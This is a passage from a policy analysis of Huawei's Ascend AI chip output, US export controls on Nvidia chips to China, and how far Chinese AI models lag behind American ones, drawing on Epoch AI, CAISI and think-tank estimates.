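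Epoch AI's breakdown of the gap suggests that the two sides are describing different years. If only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM are counted, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, for a total of nearly 200 times as much compute. By 2028 the factors are 11 and 9, for a total of about 100 times as much compute. Memory is Huawei's main problem now, but chip performance will matter nearly as much by 2028, and the equipment controls limit that performance. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to.

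### The 950PR and a forecast that missed

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025, and fewer than a million unless it obtained more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million for 2026 is nearly double the 2025 figure. Their estimates for Chinese HBM are closer. Patel and colleagues thought it would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI thought it would be enough for 240,000 950DTs. This agreement is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI took its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis and the expected type of 950DT needs a quarter less memory than a 910C.

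The larger miss was the 950PR. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei found a use for them by assigning different chips to the two stages of inference. In the first stage, prefill, a chip processes the user's whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it reads. In the second, decode, a chip writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has to read the model's weights again for each token. Slow memory therefore slows decode much more than prefill. Huawei uses the 950PR for prefill; it reads 1.6 terabytes per second, half the 910C's rate. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which reads 4 terabytes per second.

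Without the 950PR, Huawei would make 750,000 chips in 2026, equal to about 510,000 H100s. This is less than the H100 equivalent of SemiAnalysis's mix for 2025, so the prediction of a decline was right for chips with HBM but wrong for the total. The total makes Huawei's output look slightly better than it is, because it counts a 950PR as equal to a 950DT, even though a system with plenty of prefill chips still needs other chips for decode.

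### Clusters, stacking and the new roadmap

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascends, and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, joins 8,192. Nvidia's standard rack has only 72 chips, but any of them can exchange data with any other at full speed, which Huawei can't manage across 8,192. Data for a distant chip passes through several layers of switches, where congestion may slow it, so the system works best when software keeps the heaviest traffic between nearby chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is most competitive in large systems, but Huawei doesn't publish the network measurements needed to determine how well they perform.

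A good cluster helps its chips reach more of their peak performance but doesn't raise that peak, so clustering doesn't change the forecasts. Large clusters also use up scarce chips quickly. Even in McGuire's high scenario, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027.

In the longer term, Huawei is counting on LogicFolding, its name for stacking logic dies and splitting circuits between the layers. This fits more transistors into the same area without printing smaller features, and shortens some of the wires between them. The first product to use it is a phone processor. Global Times' *Huawei unveils high-performance chip for first time in 6 years* (2026) reports that the processor has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from about 155 million, citing Chinese state media.

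The Ascend line won't use LogicFolding until 2030, and AI chips are much harder to stack because they are so large. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. A stack needs two working dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work, compared with little more than 1% of the large ones, before counting bonding failures. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028, made on a much finer process.

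Huawei brought its Ascend roadmap forward at its Connect conference in September 2026. HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026) reports that the Ascend 960 will arrive in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 gigabytes of HBM, followed by a 960PR for 4-bit arithmetic in the third quarter, the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that the training version of the 960 is three quarters ahead of schedule, and that Huawei admitted supply can't keep up with demand. Huawei says its system for the 960 will handle models of up to 10 trillion parameters (Li, *Huawei Connect 2026*, 2026).

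Epoch AI made its forecast before this announcement. The new dates affect its assumptions about which chips Huawei will sell in 2027, but not its assumptions about HBM supply, which matter more. Releasing the 960 early could even lower the total computing power of Huawei's output. The 960 should perform about twice as well as a 950DT but needs three times the memory of the 96-gigabyte version that Epoch AI expects in 2026, so each gigabyte would support a third less compute. The 960PR could matter more because, if it avoids HBM as the 950PR apparently does, Huawei could make many more chips than a forecast based on Chinese HBM supply implies.

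### What the multiplication leaves out

Peak specifications overstate what Ascends do in practice. On paper a 910C has about 80% of an H100's performance, but McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found about 60%. Huawei's software, CANN, is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so programmers get less of each chip's peak performance. Ascends compare better when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers more than three times the arithmetic.

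Most of the forecasts also leave out other chipmakers. McGuire calculates that 300,000 chips from Cambricon, a Chinese rival, would add 12% to Huawei's compute for 2025 in his high scenario, while Google's AI chips would add 34% to Nvidia's. Including these chipmakers would therefore probably widen the American lead.

A more serious problem is the comparison with Nvidia's worldwide output, which measures neither the compute available to an American laboratory nor the compute a Chinese laboratory needs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a figure meant to be right only to within a factor of ten. On that estimate, Huawei's forecast output of 880,000 for 2026 would add nearly a third to China's stock, which is substantial for Chinese buyers even though it is negligible beside Nvidia's output.

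### The H20 and H200 decisions

The forecasts became political because they bear on whether American chip sales add to China's compute or replace Chinese chips. A ban would cost Nvidia revenue and do little to limit China's compute if Huawei can supply the Chinese market. If Huawei can't, most of the chips Nvidia sells there would add to China's compute.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) made the second argument about the H20 in early 2025, when Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million of the chips. Its researchers pointed out that the H20 was 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference, and that Huawei had parts for only about a million 910Cs. The US government soon blocked H20 sales, then said it would license them. Chinese regulators responded by banning imports.

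On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. McGuire, who opposed the decision, says it was made partly out of concern that Huawei would become a viable competitor. He thought Huawei's weakness showed instead that the controls were working. IFP estimated that without exports or smuggling the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending mainly on Chinese demand and on how far American companies could use 4-bit arithmetic.

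The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, disagreed that China was so short of compute. In *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), ITIF said that China had about a quarter of the world's data-centre computing capacity, compared with 44% for the United States, and a surplus at home. This and the forecasts by IFP and McGuire could both be true, because ITIF's figures cover all existing capacity and the forecasts cover new AI chips. China could have a general surplus and still lack the chips that its best laboratories want.

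Opponents of the sale also relied on Huawei's schedule. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the H200 about 30% ahead of the 910C and noted that Huawei did not expect to match the H200 until late 2027. If the 960 arrives on its new date, that advantage will end almost a year sooner, though Huawei would still have to make the chip in quantity.

McGuire's best-known estimate is that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's later figures support this, putting three million H200s at more than three times Huawei's output for 2026 and about three times what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2028. But the estimate assumes that three million chips are sold. The January 2026 rule that put the decision into effect requires case-by-case licences, and the Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean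 Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit up to one million chips.

Very few H200 chips reached China. In July Kessler of BIS told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August. Each company's American licence is understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of those must stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In August, with the first chips on their way, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, 2026). Its November forecast for the following quarter again assumes no revenue from data-centre computing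 chips there (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

*The Substrate* forecast that legal imports would supply about 60% of China's new compute in 2026. Epoch AI assumes Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese production, which would put the national total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Imports would have to reach about 1.65 million to make up 60%, and the 20,000 known H200s are about 1% of that. Even if the true number is several times as high, the forecast for imports was far too high. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) expects domestic chips to take nearly 90% of China's high-end market this year.

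IFP and McGuire were probably right about how little Huawei could make, but they misjudged how Beijing would respond. IFP expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in significant volumes, and McGuire thought Beijing had almost certainly refused the H20 to get a better chip. Washington then offered the better H200, but Beijing let in only small numbers. Beijing may be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, or it may be willing to accept a shortage of compute to help its own chip industry.

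## What Chinese AI labs and the chip market show

If Beijing is accepting a shortage of compute, Chinese AI labs have to cope with it. How they do so is evidence about two of the five claims: that Chinese models lag behind American ones, and that China becomes self-sufficient in AI chips later than it otherwise would.

### What labs use Ascend for

In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". CSIS, which quotes him, also reports his estimate that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Liang would gain from looser controls, but his company's purchases support his claim. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 60,000 Nvidia chips by early 2025. DeepSeek had also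 evaluated Huawei's CANN software, and industry sources told CSIS that the company expected to wait years for a workable alternative to Nvidia.

DeepSeek tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The failure is strong evidence that Ascend's software had serious problems at the time, because Huawei had a strong incentive to make the run succeed. But one failure by a lab used to Nvidia's tools doesn't prove that nobody can train a large model on Ascend.

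Inference is easier for Huawei than training. In training, tens of thousands of chips work on the same calculation for weeks and constantly exchange results, so a crash on one can halt them all. In inference, small groups of chips answer separate requests, so a crash loses only a few answers. Huawei employees told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company's CANN software was unstable and often crashed, which would hurt training much more than inference. Even for inference, many Ascend chips were underused in early 2025 because few models could run on them.

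Stan (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* that Huawei has since worked with DeepSeek and other Chinese companies to adapt their models to its chips. But a lab can adapt a model to Ascend after training it on other chips, so this work is no evidence that DeepSeek trained V4, its main model of 2026, on Ascend. V4 doesn't need Ascend to run either, since the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, ran it on Nvidia's H200 and B200. Epoch AI finds that Chinese labs are using more domestic chips but still choose Nvidia's when they can get them.

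### How far Chinese models lag

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of model capability. On that index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap stayed between four and 14 months.

The most careful estimate for 2026 comes from CAISI (2026), which tested V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, using the formula:

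probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times V4's odds. If V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. V4's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

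DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains most of the difference:

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench, unpublished | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
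| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% (partly estimated) | 71% |

DeepSeek did not report results for the last three tests, on which V4 did much worse. A lab can't easily tune its model to questions it has never seen, so the unpublished tests are the better guide. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the scores.

The table also shows why percentage gaps can mislead, since the same two models are six points apart on one test and 33 on another. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Stanford put Anthropic's best model just 2.7% ahead of DeepSeek's earlier this year. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the gap fell from 9% to 6% in a single month (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China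 Daily, gives about 3%, and none of these figures can be converted into months.

Rankings also change quickly with each release. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). It was further behind in hacking. British and American government testers found that it reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

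More recent estimates are both shorter and longer than CAISI's. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this suggests a shorter lag, although Epoch AI was not comparing countries. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. About eight months still seems the best single estimate, though the lag could be considerably shorter.

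### What a larger supply of compute buys

In a thread in March 2025 and in his writing for RAND, a research organisation, Lennart Heim argued that China would field competitive models despite the controls, and that a good Chinese model would not show that the controls had failed. Training one model takes only part of a country's compute. A country with much less compute falls behind in serving millions of users and running large numbers of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. China may offset some of this by concentrating its chips in a few labs. Harithas makes a similar point about concentration, but Heim puts more weight on what happens after training.

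DeepSeek's experience in early 2025 fits Heim's argument. After R1 attracted many new users, the service suffered outages and the company stopped accepting sign-ups. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it more likely ran out of computing capacity. OpenAI also lacked chips at about the same time and limited the use of its GPT-4.5 model, but it was serving some 400 million people a week. The comparison that matters is how many users and agents each country's companies can support, and at what quality.

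If Chinese companies came to serve as many users and agents as American ones, at similar quality and with far fewer chips, Heim would be wrong about the advantage that more compute gives. Cheap Chinese models are weak evidence that this could happen. The measurement company Larridin told Osmonbekov that Chinese models do reasonably well on around 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks, at a fifth of the price of American models. But price is a poor measure of compute, and American labs can adopt the efficient methods that Chinese labs publish. Foreign companies can also run open-weight Chinese models on Nvidia chips, so a model's popularity abroad doesn't show that China has the compute to serve it.

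Heim argues that a strong Chinese model isn't evidence against the controls. Anyone who uses this argument to defend them must also accept that a weak model isn't evidence for them without further evidence about compute. The defence therefore has to rest on compute usage, and reliable figures for that are much harder to find than benchmark scores.

In March 2025, Allen wrote that the United States could not count on staying more than one or two years ahead of China, however strict its controls. A lasting gap of more than two years would prove him wrong, and the longest gap Epoch AI has measured is 14 months. This supports his claim only modestly, because any lag from zero to two years would fit it.

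Allen also predicted that the controls would have their greatest effect in the future, as American labs moved to newer Nvidia chips and China stayed near 7 nanometres. If he is right, Chinese models should fall further behind American ones. The lag averaged seven months up to 2025 and was about eight months in April 2026, so there is little sign of this so far. If it is still about eight months in 2028, after several generations of better American chips, Allen will have overestimated how much the hardware gap matters for model quality.

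Heim and Allen can both be right, because American labs could stay less than a year ahead of Chinese labs in their best models while running many times more copies of those models.

### Why model quality is weak evidence about Huawei

Chinese labs have several ways to build a good model without Huawei, including using Nvidia chips bought legally. High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first controls on AI chips, and DeepSeek reported training V3, the model that preceded R1, on H800s. Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s to China in 2024.

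Smugglers supplied more AI chips to China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that they had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales. When inspectors were coming, some copied the serial numbers of servers already sent to China onto other machines. But the trade was clearly large. CSIS cites reporting on eight networks that each claimed deals worth more than $100 million.

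By a rough calculation, Huawei supplied about two-fifths of the new compute that came from H20s, smuggled chips and Ascends combined. A million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s in peak arithmetic speed, and CNAS's median estimate of smuggled chips adds nearly as much if most were H100s. SemiAnalysis's counts imply about 500,000 Ascends in 2024, equal to some 200,000 H100s if all were 910Bs. Huawei's share may have been smaller at the best labs, because they preferred Nvidia. Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, and Washington did not move to close that route until November 2026.

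Chinese labs can also train their models on the answers of stronger American ones. This is called distillation, and it gives them some of the benefit of the compute used to train the American models. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale since 2024, using subscriptions bought in bulk. Osmonbekov reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. Allen thought the earlier evidence against DeepSeek was quite strong, because its first models often identified themselves as ChatGPT.

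Better algorithms may matter even more. Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's xAI used about 100 times as much compute to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for V3.1, which came out six months later. The two models score almost the same on Epoch's index. With differences that large, outsiders can't tell from a model's quality how many chips its developer used, let alone which company made them.

Some analysts credit the controls for this efficiency. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs found more efficient methods because they had less compute. Allen is sceptical, because every leading lab was already trying to save compute and High-Flyer had cared about efficiency before the controls began. Western researchers have reproduced DeepSeek's methods, so they work, whatever prompted them.

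### Whether the controls help Huawei

Some critics go further and argue that the controls backfire. Balbontin (2025), in *Backfire*, makes the case in a report for ITIF. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes a similar case about AI chips, and he has an obvious interest in selling to China. The argument needs four premises:

- The controls cost American companies sales.
- Huawei gains revenue and customers as a result.
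- Huawei turns the money, and what it learns from those customers, into better chips and software.
- Huawei therefore becomes independent sooner, and competes with American companies abroad.

Balbontin estimates that American companies lost at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. Most of that loss fell on suppliers to Huawei's phone, computer and telecoms businesses, such as Qualcomm and Intel, and not on Nvidia's sales to Chinese AI labs. Allen points out that Nvidia could sell every chip it could make, so a chip withheld from China went to a customer elsewhere. As long as that remains true, the controls hurt Nvidia's position in China more than its revenue.

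Huawei has gained customers. China Money Network (2026) puts its expected chip revenue at about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. That is less than the $17 billion Nvidia earned in China in the year to January 2025. Huawei said in September that it couldn't meet demand. When a company already sells all it can make, more customers may let it raise prices, but they don't give it more memory or dies. In the short run, then, the controls on Huawei's inputs limit what it can gain from the controls on Nvidia's sales.

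The extra $4.5 billion in chip revenue may also matter less to Huawei than critics suppose. It is less than 4% of the company's 2024 revenue of $124 billion, and Huawei spends more than $27 billion a year on research and development, so it could probably have paid for Ascend without the extra money. A guaranteed market may do more for Huawei's suppliers, who can build new factories with less fear that Nvidia will return and take their customers.

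The argument is most convincing for software. Nvidia's tools improved partly because leading labs kept using them for demanding work and reporting what broke. Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei's CANN software, since scarce compute makes them work close to the hardware and the controls push more of that work onto Ascend. DeepSeek would be an especially useful partner because its engineers have already written code below the level of CUDA to get more out of their Nvidia chips. But this kind of change is slow. Google needed two or three years to benefit much from moving its own AI work to new software on chips it designed, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei is still at an early stage.

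Much of Balbontin's evidence comes from outside AI. After Huawei was cut off from American suppliers, it launched its own operating system, replaced more than 13,000 components and slightly raised its share of the world telecoms equipment market. He shows that the company can survive a ban. But he writes that Huawei had anticipated American restrictions since 2012 and invested heavily to prepare for them, which makes it harder to attribute these results to the restrictions.

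Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said of President Trump, "Pass on our thanks to him," in an interview that the *New York Times* published on 26 November 2026. He said the American campaign had made Huawei "a company of our own country". *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Huawei's chairman had thanked the US government in June for the growth of China's chip industry. Both men would like Americans to believe that sanctions are futile. Their gratitude is also hard to reconcile with Beijing's request, in trade talks, for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory.

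Beijing was trying to replace American technology well before 2022. Under what CSIS calls the 3-5-2 policy, the Communist Party ordered government agencies and many state companies to remove all foreign technology within three years. Huawei planned to meet some of the demand in 2020 with an AI chip made by TSMC. US export rules that year cut off Huawei's supply, and Nvidia got the business. In that case the controls delayed Huawei's rise as a domestic champion, which critics say the controls caused.

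Beijing has since blocked the H20 and let in only small numbers of H200s, so lifting the American controls would not by itself win back Nvidia's Chinese customers. Critics can answer that Beijing can refuse Nvidia only because it has Huawei as an alternative, and that the controls helped to make Huawei good enough. Import decisions alone can't show whether they are right. Better evidence would be a leading Chinese lab choosing Ascend to train its best model when it could freely buy Nvidia's chips.

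Evidence that Huawei can compete abroad is thin. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Malaysia is leaning towards the Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth about $494 million. Malaysia would be the first foreign government to openly choose Chinese AI chips over American ones, and it would be defying the BIS guidance of May 2025. As of September, nobody had signed anything. If the sale goes ahead, American companies would lose a customer and Huawei would gain a foothold outside China. But as long as Huawei can't meet demand at home, each chip it sends to Malaysia leaves one fewer for Chinese companies.
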